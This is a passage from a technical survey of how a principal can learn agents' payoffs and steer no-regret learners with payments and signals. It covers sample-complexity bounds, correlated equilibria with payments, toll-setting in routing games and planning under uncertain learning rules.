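With several agents, the principal has to keep the others' actions fixed while it learns one agent's payoffs. It does this with signals. In the Stag Hunt, with all payoffs divided by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1, the principal signals player 2 to hunt and pays her 2 for doing so. This makes hunting better for her by at least 1 whatever player 1 does. The principal sends player 1 a different signal, which it uses only for measuring payoffs, and gives him payments from the zero-sum game. Hunting gives him 1 and gathering gives him 0.8, so his payments settle at 0.9 for hunting and 1.1 for gathering.

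In the next phase, the principal signals player 2 to gather. Player 1 now gets 0 from hunting and 0.4 from gathering, and his payments settle at 1.2 and 0.8. Two more phases, with the players' roles reversed, cover the rest of the game. In general, the principal needs one phase for each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions.

Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent's regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$ for each signal separately. An agent can achieve this by running a separate copy of its learning algorithm for each signal. The bound has to hold at every point in the game, which is hardly more demanding than requiring it at the end. An environment that could push the regret above the bound halfway through could then keep it there until the end by making all actions equally good for the rest of the game.

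Without signals, player 2 could build up a large lead while the principal was still learning player 1's payoffs. She is paid 2 for hunting in one phase and 2 for gathering in the next. If she plays the paid action both times, she earns more than either fixed action would have, by about 2 for every round in a phase. When the principal then tries to learn her payoffs, she loses at most about 2.2 a round by ignoring the payments. Her lead would therefore let her gather through most of that phase, and the principal would learn nothing from it. With signals, the money she made by following instructions doesn't count towards her regret under the measuring signal. Her regret still carries over from one measuring phase to the next, but the zero-sum payments keep her from getting far ahead in those phases.

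Let $M$ be the number of possible combinations of actions, $n$ the number of agents and $m$ the largest number of actions that any agent has. The proof gives a number of rounds proportional to

$$\frac{nm^3M^3 + n^4m^4M^2C^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ten agents with two actions each, $M$ is 1,024 and the expression is about $2.5 \times 10^{11}/\varepsilon^2$ when $C = 1$. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to optimise the dependence on $M$.

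### Differences too small to detect

No scheme of payments and signals can avoid the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$. Suppose a consumer's regret may be up to 100 over 10,000 weeks. Her gap is 0.4, but she always chooses as if it were 0.41. She makes mistakes only when the subsidy is between 0.40 and 0.41, so she loses at most 0.01 a week, or 100 in total. She behaves exactly like a consumer whose gap is 0.41 and who never makes a mistake. The principal therefore cannot detect a payoff difference smaller than the agent's average regret, here 0.01 a week.

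In the general version, Zhang and colleagues reserve half the permitted regret for the agent's own learning. They conclude that the principal needs at least $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 2,500 weeks. The zero-sum method needs at most about 58,000 weeks to bring both payments within 0.01.

A second lower bound comes from how much information the principal gets each round. With ten agents and two actions each, the game contains 5,120 unknown payoff differences. If each can take any of the 51 values 0, 0.02, 0.04, ..., 1, specifying them all takes about 29,000 bits. The principal sees one of 1,024 combinations of actions each round, which gives at most ten bits, so learning all the differences takes at least 2,900 rounds. With twenty agents, the same calculation gives about 3 million rounds. In general, this bound is of order $nM\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log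 M$.

The first bound has a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ because the principal assumes only that the agents have low regret, which leaves them free to make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also study agents that never take an action ruled out by repeatedly eliminating dominated ones. For these agents, the principal can again use a binary search for each agent and each combination of actions, which takes a number of rounds proportional to $nM\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

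### The total payment

With several agents, the minimum total payment is roughly proportional to the minimum number of rounds. The upper limit holds because Zhang and colleagues pay each agent at most a fixed amount per round, so the total is at most proportional to the number of agents times the number of rounds.

The proof of the lower limit adds an agent who can block the others. Suppose the Stag Hunt takes place in a forest whose owner earns 1 in every round he keeps it closed and nothing when he opens it. While the forest is closed, both players get 0 whatever they do. To learn anything about the hunt, the principal has to pay the owner at least 1 per round to open it. The total payment needed to learn the three-agent game is therefore at least the number of rounds needed to learn the two-player hunt.

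This argument doesn't apply when there is only one agent, and the principal can then save money. Regret depends only on payoff differences, so the government could subtract the smaller payment from both. It would then offer about 0.4 for the clean good and nothing for the dirty one. Since the consumer buys each good about half the time, this costs about 0.2 a week instead of 1.

Learning the payoffs costs even less when there is a single agent who always best-responds. The government can raise its offer from zero by 0.01 a week until the consumer accepts at 0.41, so it pays her only once. In the seven-week binary search, it paid her three times, for a total of 1.34. Zhang and colleagues prove that with such an agent, raising offers gradually keeps the total payment below a fixed amount for any precision $\varepsilon$, although the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon$.

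### Short tests under new signals

Signals can also make binary search work. If the government announces a new programme with each offer, and the consumer's regret is low within each programme, a lead built up under earlier offers cannot distort her response. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this search would still be slower than the zero-sum game method by a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Yorulmaz and Başar remove that factor by making the early tests short. While the range of possible gaps is wide, the principal can make offers far from the true gap and get a clear response in a few rounds. One offer could still fall close to the gap by chance, where the agent is nearly indifferent and may do anything, so the principal tests two offers in each step, at one quarter and three quarters of the range. These are half the range apart, so at least one is a quarter of the range or more from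 the true gap.

For the consumer, the first offers are 0.25 and 0.75. With $C = 1$, each test lasts 256 weeks, and her regret in each is at most $\sqrt{256} = 16$. The principal concludes that clean is the better choice if she buys it in at least three quarters of the weeks, and that dirty is better if she buys clean in at most one quarter. Any share in between is inconclusive. At 0.75, each dirty purchase costs her 0.35, so she can make at most 45 of them and must buy clean in at least 82% of the weeks. At 0.25, each clean purchase costs her 0.15, so she could make up to 106 of them, or 41%, and leave the test inconclusive.

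The principal allows for her mistakes when it updates the range. If she buys clean in 192 of the 256 weeks at 0.75, the gap could still be larger than 0.75, but by no more than 16/192, or 0.083, because her regret would otherwise exceed 16. The new upper limit is 0.833. If she also buys dirty in at least 192 weeks at 0.25, the new lower limit is 0.167.

Each pair of tests shrinks the range to at most five sixths of its previous size. The tests get longer as the range shrinks, fast enough that the last few make up most of the total length. For one agent with $m$ actions, the total length is proportional to $mC^2/\varepsilon^2$. With several agents, the principal again pays the others 2 for keeping to fixed actions, and the total length is proportional to $Mn^3C^2/\varepsilon^2$. In the game with ten agents, this expression is about 250,000 times smaller than the one for the zero-sum method.

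Because its constants are high, the search can take up to about 34 million weeks for two goods, $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, against about 58,000 for the zero-sum method. By these worst-case figures, the search is faster only for agents with more than about 36 actions. The search also requires the principal to know $C$ to set the length of the tests, whereas the zero-sum method can run without it.

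### Learning in games with several stages

The government can't observe what the consumer would buy in a shop she never enters, but it can pay her to enter. Yorulmaz and Başar turn this idea into a method for general sequential games.

The principal picks a complete plan of action for every agent, then selects one agent, one of that agent's decision points and one action available there. It pays the other agents for following the plan along the path of play. It pays the selected agent for following the plan everywhere except at the chosen point, where it adds the test payment if the agent takes the chosen action. It counts only the rounds in which play reaches that point and every agent otherwise follows the plan.

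The other agents may intend to deviate from the plan at stages that play doesn't reach. The principal can't see these intentions, but the selected agent might avoid an action because of what the others would do after it. The principal therefore pays the selected agent extra if another agent deviates while the selected agent keeps to its own part of the plan. The extra payment is large enough to cover anything the selected agent could lose.

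These tests show how much better one action is than another at a given point, assuming that everyone follows the plan elsewhere. They don't show the agent's payoff from each ending. The principal can still use the differences to compare any two plans for an agent, by turning one into the other one decision at a time. The error in the comparison is at most $2\varepsilon$ per decision point.

Payments can't change how often chance leads to a particular stage. If chance leads there in only one round out of 1,000, the principal needs at least 2,300 rounds to learn the payoff difference at that stage with a failure rate of 5%. The upper bound is much larger because it grows with the inverse square of the probability of reaching the stage, so a stage reached once in 1,000 rounds could take a million times as long as one reached in every round.

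The number of tests also grows quickly. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, each player has six decision points with two actions each. That gives 64 plans per player, 4,096 pairs of plans and up to 98,304 quantities to learn. With two players and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof allows more than 100 million rounds for each quantity. Yorulmaz and Başar's experiments on Kuhn poker report only the rounds in which the principal was steering, so they don't show how long the learning takes in practice.

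The next table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants. In the last row, $J$ is the number of quantities to learn and $\rho$ is the probability of reaching the least likely stage when everyone follows the plan. The upper bound in that row also leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Game | Zhang and colleagues | Yorulmaz and Başar | Every method needs at least the larger of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | $(m^3 + C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $mC^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $m\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log m$ and $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
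| Several agents | $(nm^3M^3 + n^4m^4M^2C^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $Mn^3C^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $nM\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log M$ and $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Several stages | none | $Jn^2/(\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $J\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log J$, $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/\rho$ |

The table's bound for Zhang and colleagues comes from the proof in the conference version of their paper. Yorulmaz and Başar list a weaker bound in their own comparison, one that grows as $M^5$.

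### Agents that carry experience between signals

Part of the improvement comes from a stronger assumption about the agents. Zhang and colleagues allow regret of $C\sqrt{T}$ under each signal, where $T$ is the length of the whole game. Yorulmaz and Başar allow only $C\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of rounds with that signal. In a game of a million weeks, the first assumption permits a regret of 1,000 under every signal. The consumer could buy dirty in all 256 weeks of the test at 0.75, because this would add only 90 to her regret. If the tests were long enough for the weaker assumption, the number of rounds in the search would grow as $M^2$ instead of $M$.

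The search also uses far more signals. In the game with ten agents, the zero-sum method needs three per agent, or 30 in total. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the search may need up to 9 million in total, because every agent gets a new signal for each test. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the agents keep a separate learning state for each signal and update it only in rounds with that signal.

Suppose instead that the consumer ignores the signals and has low regret only overall. In the first two tests, she buys dirty at 0.25 and clean at 0.75, and the government correctly narrows the range to between 0.167 and 0.833. She has now earned 448, compared with 358 if she had always bought dirty. The next offer is 0.333, for 576 weeks. Buying clean at that price costs her 0.067 a week, or 38 over the whole test, so she can do it every week and still earn more than either fixed choice would have earned her.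 The government would then conclude that the gap is at most 0.389, which excludes the true gap of 0.4, and later tests can't correct the error.

How plausible the assumption is depends on the agent. Software can easily run a separate copy of its algorithm for each signal. An agent that already knows its payoffs and best-responds in every round satisfies the assumption without keeping separate records, because it never has regret. The assumption is less plausible for a person who is still learning. A shopper who has grown used to the clean good under one programme will probably keep buying it for a while under the next, even if the government gives the programme a new name.

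With a single agent, the principal can avoid the assumption by using the zero-sum method, which needs no signals. For several agents, Zhang and colleagues leave open how much a principal can learn from payments alone, and Yorulmaz and Başar suggest studying weaker assumptions about regret in future work.

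## How good an outcome can the principal reach without knowing the payoffs?

Once the principal has estimated the payoffs, it can use the estimates to get the outcome it wants. But learning takes rounds and money, and the estimates are still slightly wrong at the end. We can measure the resulting loss by comparing the principal's result with the best it could have achieved if it had known every payoff from the start.

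### The best mix of signals and payments

Zhang and colleagues use a benchmark they call a correlated equilibrium with payments. In each round, the principal draws a combination of actions $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$, privately tells each agent its own action, and pays agents for following. It must set the probabilities and payments so that no agent expects to gain by disobeying. The principal's result is the average per round of its benefit $U_0(a)$ minus all payments. The payments can continue forever without shrinking to zero if the benefit is large enough.

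An agent sees only its own recommendation, so what matters to it is the average payment that comes with that recommendation. Let $Q_i(a_i)$ be what the principal pays agent $i$ for following the recommendation $a_i$, averaged over all rounds, including those with other recommendations. The best equilibrium solves

$$\max_{\mu,\,Q}\; \sum_{a} \mu(a)\,U_0(a) - \sum_{i}\sum_{a_i} Q_i(a_i)$$

subject to the following condition for every agent $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b$:

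$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[U_i(b, a_{-i}) - U_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] \le Q_i(a_i).$$

The left side is what the agent would gain by playing $b$ whenever the principal recommends $a_i$. The payments must also be non-negative and the probabilities must add up to 1. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. For ten agents with two actions each, it has 1,024 probabilities and 20 payments, and each additional agent doubles the number of probabilities.

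For the consumer, the solution is to recommend the clean good every week and pay her 0.4. If a clean purchase is worth 1 to the government, the value is 0.6.

With several agents, signals can replace some of the payments. Suppose a city wants both drivers at the crossroads to wait so that a tram can pass. This is worth $V$ to the city, and any other outcome is worth nothing. As before, a driver gets 0 for waiting, 1 for driving while the other waits and −10 in a collision. The city tells both to wait with probability $p$, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen at random, to drive. A driver who is told to wait doesn't know what the other has been told. Driving would gain him 1 if the other is waiting and lose him 10 if the other is driving, so the condition is

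$$p - 10 \cdot \frac{1-p}{2} \le Q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q \ge 6p - 5.$$

The city doesn't have to pay anything up to $p = 5/6$. Beyond that, each additional percentage point costs it 0.12 for the two drivers together, so paying is worthwhile only if $V$ is more than 12. In that case the city tells both drivers to wait every time and pays each of them 1. If $V$ is 6, the best value is 5, which the city gets from signals alone. If $V$ is 20, it would get 16.7 from signals alone and gets 18 by also paying.

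### Why payments may have to depend on signals

These payments reward a player for following a recommendation, not for taking an action regardless of what the principal recommended. Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a version of matching pennies in which two players each choose X or Y. Player 1 gets 1 if their choices differ, and player 2 gets 1 if they match. The principal loses an enormous amount if both choose X and is otherwise indifferent.

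The principal recommends X to player 1 and Y to player 2 in a third of the rounds, Y to player 1 and X to player 2 in another third, and Y to both in the rest. A player who is told Y has no reason to disobey, because the other is equally likely to be playing X or Y. Player 1 also has no reason to disobey when he is told X, because he knows that player 2 is playing Y. But when player 2 is told X, she knows that player 1 is playing Y and would rather match him, so the principal promises her 1 for following that recommendation. It pays this in a third of the rounds, so the value is −1/3.

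If the payment could depend only on the actions, player 2 would get 1 for playing X against Y even when the principal had told her to play Y. In those rounds, obeying would give her ½ on average, while playing X would give her 1 for certain, either from matching or from the payment. The principal would therefore have to pay her for playing Y too. The principal's best alternative is to tell player 2 to always play Y, tell player 1 to play X or Y equally often, and pay him 1 for playing Y. That costs ½ a round, so the value drops to −½.

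### The limit for a principal that knows the game

Zhang and colleagues prove that a principal can't beat this benchmark by exploiting how agents learn if those agents are no-regret learners that also have no swap regret. This holds even if the principal knows the game exactly. An agent has no swap regret if it wouldn't have gained by replacing one action with another every time it took the first. Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret also compares the consumer's purchases with rules such as "buy dirty whenever I bought clean, and clean whenever I bought dirty".

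This protects the agents because an agent that could gain on average by disobeying in a round picked at random from the $T$ rounds would have swap regret. The signals, payments and actions over the whole game therefore form a correlated equilibrium with payments, apart from a small error, so the principal's average result can exceed the benchmark by at most a term of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Other no-regret learners may be easier to exploit. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Deng, Schneider and Sivan on games without payments, in which a leader gets more than the Stackelberg value against some common no-regret algorithms. A principal that doesn't know the learning rule can't count on this, and in some games knowing the rule wouldn't help. For example, by the earlier bound on total subsidies, the government can keep at most $0.6 + R(T)/T$ a week from the consumer, whatever no-regret rule she uses.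 With a regret bound of 100 over 10,000 weeks, that is 0.61.

### What ignorance costs

Zhang and colleagues also give a method for a principal that starts without knowing the payoffs. The principal learns them with the zero-sum method, solves the linear program for the estimated game, and steers the agents to the solution for the remaining rounds.

If each estimated payoff is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the difference between two of them is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. The principal therefore adds $2\varepsilon$ to every payment, and a small bonus $\rho$ so that obeying is strictly better. Suppose the government knows each payoff to within 0.01 and uses a bonus of 0.03. Its estimate of the gap is between 0.38 and 0.42, so it offers between 0.43 and 0.47. The consumer gains at least 0.03 a week by buying clean, and the government keeps at least 0.53 of the possible 0.6.

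The principal loses something in four ways:

- It pays the agents during the learning stage without getting the actions it wants. The consumer costs the government about 1 a week at this stage and buys clean about half the time, so the government loses 0.5 a week instead of gaining 0.6.
- Its estimates are slightly wrong, so it may choose the wrong equilibrium, and it has to pay the margin of $2\varepsilon$.
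- It pays the bonus in every round.
- Agents still disobey in some rounds, despite the bonus.

In the proof, each learning phase lasts $T^{2/3}$ rounds and the bonus is $T^{-1/4}$. Leaving out constants, the average losses per round are:

| Rounds | Length of a learning phase | Learning stage | Estimation error | Bonus | Disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 464 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
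| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 100 million | 215,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The total loss shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, a rate set by the losses from the bonus and the disobedience. A principal that knew the payoffs but not the learning rule would also have these two losses if it used the same steering method. Not knowing the payoffs adds only losses that shrink faster, as $T^{-1/3}$.

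This comparison assumes that the agents' regret during the learning stage is small relative to the length of that stage. If their regret can reach $C\sqrt{T}$ within that stage, where $T$ is the length of the whole game, the principal needs learning phases of about $T^{3/4}$ rounds. All four losses then shrink as $T^{-1/4}$, so the overall rate stays the same but learning accounts for more of the loss.

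The constants are large even in small games. With two agents and two actions each, learning takes four phases, or 40,000 rounds of a million-round game. If its benefit is between 0 and 1, the principal can lose up to 5 in each of these rounds, with 1 in lost benefit and 2 in payments to each agent. This averages 0.2 a round over the whole game. With $C = 1$, the bound on the loss from disobedience adds 0.63 a round. The total of 0.83 is close to the benefit's whole range, so the guarantee is nearly worthless for a game of this length.

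### Steering while still learning

With the two-stage method, the principal benefits little until it has finished learning. *Learn-Compute-Steer*, an algorithm by Yorulmaz and Başar, starts steering almost immediately and improves its recommendations as it learns. It works in multi-stage games where the principal sees only the path of play.

Yorulmaz and Başar use a lower benchmark, the best correlated equilibrium that holds without payments, and require the average payment to shrink to zero. For the consumer, this benchmark is 0 instead of 0.6, because she always buys dirty if nobody pays her. For the city that values the tram at 20, it is 16.7 instead of 18. Since the game has several stages, the principal draws a complete plan for each agent but reveals each recommendation only when the agent reaches the decision it applies to. If an agent disobeys, the principal stops advising that agent.

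The algorithm uses a shrinking share of rounds for learning. Round $t$ is a learning round if $t^{3/4}$ has just reached or passed a whole number, so there are 1,000 learning rounds in the first 10,000 and about 31,600 in the first million. In these rounds, the principal runs the payment tests from the previous section. If steering rounds interrupt a test, the principal resumes it in the next learning round. Once the principal has estimated every payoff difference to a given accuracy, it halves the permitted error and starts again, using the old estimates in the meantime. Until it has its first set of estimates, it assumes that nobody would gain by disobeying.

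The principal also updates its recommendations in every round by running two no-regret algorithms against each other. Solving a linear program each time would be slow, because the program has a variable for every combination of complete plans. The first algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the recommendations to increase the principal's benefit. The second searches for the kind of disobedience that would benefit an agent most according to the latest estimates, and the first is penalized by $T^{1/8}$ times that gain.

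In the remaining rounds, the principal steers the agents by drawing recommendations from the average of all the probabilities so far and paying according to Zhang, Farina and colleagues' rule for a principal that sees only the path of play. The bonus for full obedience is $T^{-1/8}$, and the larger payment to agents that obey when others don't is $8nT^{1/8}$. In a game with two agents and 100 million rounds, the bonus is 0.1 and the larger payment is 160.

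Up to logarithmic factors, the steering gap and the shortfall in the principal's benefit shrink as $T^{-1/4}$, and the average payment shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$. Halving the steering gap therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, and halving the average payment takes 256 times as many. If we subtract payments from the benefit, as Zhang and colleagues do, the result approaches its benchmark at the slower rate of $T^{-1/8}$.

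Zhang, Farina and colleagues got the same powers of $T$ for a principal that sees only the path of play but knows the payoffs and the target. Not knowing the payoffs therefore makes the constants larger without slowing the rate. This assumes that agents learn separately under each signal. The proof also needs the penalty weight to be large enough for the game. Let $\lambda^*$ be an upper bound on the extra benefit the principal could get per unit that agents would gain by disobeying. The main argument applies once there are about $(2\lambda^*+1)^8$ rounds, which is 6,561 if $\lambda^*$ is 1 and 214 million if it is 5.

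Yorulmaz and Başar tested the algorithm on a Stag Hunt in which both players get 1 if they hunt stag together and 0.6 if they both hunt hare. If they split, the one hunting hare gets 0.7 and the other gets nothing. The principal wanted to maximize their average payoff. It began with nearly uniform recommendations, which would give an average of 0.575 out of a possible 1 if both players obeyed. In 20 runs, the players began to obey after the first few updates, so the principal soon had to pay only the bonus. Its recommendations improved more slowly. From ten starting points, play first followed the early recommendations towards an even mix of stag and hare, then moved towards both players hunting stag. The target was easy because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium.

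They also ran the algorithm ten times on Kuhn poker, the three-card game from the previous section. Over 50,000 steering rounds, the steering gap, the shortfall in benefit and the average payments all fell after an unstable start. Every player in both games used CFR+, so these experiments don't show how the algorithm performs with other learning rules.

### Reaching a target without identifying the payoffs

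Both methods estimate every payoff difference in the game, which is slow when there are many agents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a principal can steer agents without learning so much.

The principal can always get the agent to take an action by paying it more than it could lose by doing so. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any consumer will switch to the clean good for a subsidy of 1.03, though one with a regret bound of 100 may take a long time to switch. But at that subsidy, a government that values each purchase at 1 loses 0.03 a week, when it could have gained almost 0.6. The principal needs information about the payoffs mainly to avoid overpaying, and in some games it can find the right payments without working out the payoffs.

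*Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) studies an authority that sets tolls to get a particular amount of traffic on each road, for example to keep cars away from schools and hospitals. Each driver takes the route with the lowest total of delay and toll, and roads get slower as they fill up. The authority doesn't know how much slower they get, and can only set tolls and see how the traffic settles.

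Suppose drivers choose between roads A and B, and a share $x$ of them takes A. Road A takes $10 + 20x$ minutes and road B takes $20 + 20(1-x)$. Without tolls, 75% of drivers take A, since both roads then take 25 minutes. The authority wants an even split, and a toll on A worth 10 minutes produces one.

The authority can find this toll, but it can't learn the delays from the traffic alone. If road A took $10 + 30x$ minutes and road B took $30 + 10(1-x)$, drivers would split the same way at every toll. A toll of 10 minutes would still produce an even split, so the authority doesn't need to know which description of the delays is correct.

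The authority searches for the toll by guessing the delays and setting the toll that would be right if the guess were true. Suppose it guesses correctly for A but thinks that B takes $30 + 20(1-x)$ minutes. It then sets a toll of 20 minutes, and only 25% of drivers take A. If the guess were true, A would now take 35 minutes including the toll and B would take 45, so drivers on B would switch to A. They don't, so the guess must be wrong. The same observation rules out every other guess in which B with 75% of the traffic takes over 20 minutes longer than A with 25%.

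This condition is linear in the unknown numbers, so it divides the possible guesses with a flat boundary. Bhaskar and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, which encloses the remaining guesses in an oval, tries the one at the centre, and, after each failure, draws a smaller oval around what is left. The search ends when the traffic matches the target, even if many guesses remain. The number of trials grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If delays increase linearly with traffic, the method finds tolls that produce the target exactly. For more general delays, it finds tolls that come close. It can also handle roads that the authority can't toll and caps on what any driver pays.

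Bhaskar and colleagues need fewer trials in simpler cases. If all drivers have the same start and destination and delays are linear, the number of trials is roughly proportional to the square of the number of roads. In networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, it is nearly proportional to the number of roads, and no method can do much better.

An authority that can't charge tolls may be able to direct part of the traffic. In general networks, learning the delays well enough to predict how the other drivers would respond can take exponentially many trials. In networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, the authority can find a way to reach the target, if one exists, in at most as many trials as there are roads.

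These methods can skip most of the learning because drivers affect each other only through the amount of traffic on each road. The authority needs one toll per road, however many drivers there are, while the general methods learn a payoff difference for every combination of the other agents' actions. Each set of tolls leads to only one pattern of traffic, so the authority learns something about the delays from a failed attempt. In the Stag Hunt, the same payments can leave the players in either equilibrium, so the principal may learn from a failed attempt only that they settled in the wrong one.

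The authority also has to wait for traffic to settle, because Bhaskar and colleagues assume that each trial shows the equilibrium, exactly or approximately. If drivers were still adjusting to earlier tolls, the authority could rule out the correct guess.

### When the principal also has to choose the target

A toll that achieves an even split is useful only if the authority wants an even split. Suppose it wants to minimise the average journey time. The best share on A is then 62.5% with the first pair of delays in the example and 50% with the second. The traffic is the same in both cases, so the authority can't tell which target to choose unless it also measures journey times.

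A principal that sees its own benefit after each trial can search for the best target. *Optimising* from purchases in this way is the subject of *Watch and Learn* (2015), where one example is a producer that wants to maximise profit. Suppose a buyer values $x$ units of a good at $2\sqrt{x}$. At a price of $p$ per unit, she buys $1/p^2$ units. If each unit costs the producer 0.5, its profit is

$$\frac{1}{p} - \frac{0.5}{p^2} = \sqrt{x} - 0.5x.$$

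The producer earns the most, 0.5, by charging 1 and selling one unit. As a function of price, profit is concave (it curves downwards) up to a price of 1.5 and curves upwards after that. As a function of quantity, profit is concave everywhere, so it has no local peak lower than its maximum, and a producer that keeps adjusting quantity in whichever direction increases profit will approach the best quantity.

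With one good, searching over prices would also work, because profit has only one peak. With several goods, profit as a function of prices may have local peaks below the maximum, even if it is concave in the quantities. The producer can then search over quantities instead, finding the prices that make the buyer choose each set of quantities it tries, as the road authority does with tolls, without having to work out the buyer's valuation.

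This kind of search works only if purchases change gradually with the price. The consumer who buys either the clean or the dirty good switches all at once when the subsidy crosses the gap, so the government learns nothing from small changes in the subsidy before then.

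## How does the principal plan when the learning rule is uncertain?

Suppose again that the principal knows the payoffs but not the learning rule. The earlier guarantees cover any no-regret learner, however unlikely, so their bounds are loose. If the principal can list the learning rules its agents might plausibly use, it can plan for those alone. Huang and colleagues study this setting, where the principal practices in simulators and then gets a single run with the real agents.

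They call their agents Markovian, because the next strategies depend only on the present strategies and rewards:

$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid \pi_t,\; r + u_t).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agents' mixed strategies in round $t$, $r$ is their base rewards, $u_t$ is the payments, and $f$ is the learning rule, which may involve chance. The principal sees $\pi_t in every round. Markovian agents don't track past earnings, so they can't offset later losses with earlier gains, as the consumer did when her regret was −40.

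### Fast and slow learners in the Stag Hunt

In a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, if both players hunt with probability ½, hunting is worth 2.5 and gathering 3, so the players drift towards gathering. A bonus of 1 for hunting raises its value to 3.5, which reverses the drift.

The speed of the drift depends on the learning rule. Huang and colleagues' main example is natural policy gradient, also known as replicator dynamics. In this game, this rule multiplies each player's odds of hunting by $e^{\eta d}$ in every round, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d$ is how much more hunting is worth than gathering. With a bonus of 1, one round raises the probability of hunting from 0.5 to 0.51 if the learning rate is 0.1, and to 0.62 if it is 1, so the principal can tell the two kinds of learner apart after one round. A bonus of 0.5 would make both actions equally good, so neither kind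 would change its probability of hunting and the principal couldn't tell them apart.

If both players hunt with probability $p$, hunting is worth $5p$ and gathering is worth $4p + 2(1-p)$, so $d = 3p - 2$ without payments. Above $p = 2/3$, the players drift towards hunting by themselves and the principal can stop paying. Getting them there in one round takes a bonus of about 1.2 for fast learners and 7.4 for slow ones. The table shows the expected payment per player until both pass 2/3, if the two kinds are equally likely:

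| Plan | Fast learners | Slow learners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 7.4 in the first round | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Pay 1 in every round | 1.12 | 5.68 | 3.40 |
| Pay 1, then what the observed rate requires | 0.70 | 4.03 | 2.37 |
| Pay the right bonus, with the rate known | 0.60 | 3.72 | 2.16 |

Testing the players for one round costs only 0.21 more on average than knowing the rate from the start. A principal with a deadline would spend somewhat more in every row, because the drift is weak just above 2/3. At $p$ = 0.669, for example, hunting is better by only 0.007.

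### One plan for every candidate

The best plan in this example depends on what the principal has already seen. Players who hunt with probability 0.62 may be fast learners after one round of bonuses or slow learners after about eight. Fast learners need a further bonus of about 0.33, and slow learners need about 2.1. A plan based only on the players' current strategies would have to give both types the same bonus.

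Huang and colleagues therefore search over plans that can respond to the whole history. They choose the plan $\psi$ that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}_{\psi, f}\Big[\beta\, G(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\pi_t, u_t)\Big],$$

where $F$ is the list of candidate rules, $G$ scores the agents' strategies after the last round, $C$ is the expected payment in a round, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much the outcome matters relative to the payments. The principal solves this problem in simulation and doesn't revise the plan during the real run. It doesn't need to, because the plan already specifies how to respond to anything the agents might do.

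The best plan is Pareto optimal. No other plan can reduce the steering gap or the cost under one candidate without increasing one of them under some candidate. If the weight is large enough, the plan also has a small gap under every candidate. Suppose that some plan keeps the gap below $\varepsilon/|F|$ whichever candidate is true. In a one-stage game with $N$ agents and payments of at most $U$, no plan can spend more than $UNT$. The best plan's average gap can then exceed $\varepsilon/|F|$ by at most $UNT/\beta$, because otherwise the other plan would score higher even if it spent the maximum. Since no gap is negative, the gap under any one candidate is at most $|F|$ times the average, or

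$$\varepsilon + \frac{|F|\,UNT}{\beta}.$$

To keep the second term below $\varepsilon'$, the principal needs a weight of at least $|F|UNT/\varepsilon'$. With two players, two candidates, 500 rounds, payments of up to 10 and $\varepsilon'$ = 0.01, the minimum is 2 million. At that weight, the payments hardly matter except in choosing between plans with nearly the same outcome. The guarantee doesn't cover the plans that Huang and colleagues tested on the Stag Hunt. They used weights between 20 and 70, far below what the guarantee requires, and they rewarded the simulated principal for progress in every round because a single reward after round 500 gave it too little to learn from.

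The guarantee also assumes that a plan with a small gap exists. Huang and colleagues prove that one does for agents that learn by natural policy gradient, if the principal knows the learning rule, has enough rounds and can pay enough. The agents can start from any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and their updates can be noisy or biased as long as they tend towards better-paying actions. If the rule is unknown, such a plan still exists when the principal can identify the rule early and has time left to steer the agents from wherever they have ended up. If some payment always separates the candidate rules by a fixed amount, the number of rounds needed to identify the right one grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

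### Tracking a belief over a few candidates

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so the principal can't work out a response to each one. With a short list of candidates, it can summarise the history by its belief, the probability of each candidate given everything it has seen. It can then use the same payments after any two histories that lead to the same strategies and the same belief.

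To train its plan, the principal draws a candidate at random, simulates a run, and updates its belief after each round with Bayes' rule. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the plan according to the final outcome and the payments. After many simulated runs, the principal uses the plan on the real agents.

Huang and colleagues tested this on the Stag Hunt. The players' learning rate varied randomly from round to round around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The principal saw each round's rate. A rate of 1.0 is 1.65 times as likely if the mean is 1.0 as if it is 0.7, so seeing it once raises the principal's belief that the mean is 1.0 from 50% to only 62%. After 20 rounds, the principal would favour the right mean about 99% of the time.

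The researchers compared the belief-based plan with two plans that each assumed one of the means. A run counts as a success if the final gap is at most 0.01. The figures are averages over 25 starting points:

| Plan | Success, mean 0.7 | Cost, mean 0.7 | Success, mean 1.0 | Cost, mean 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
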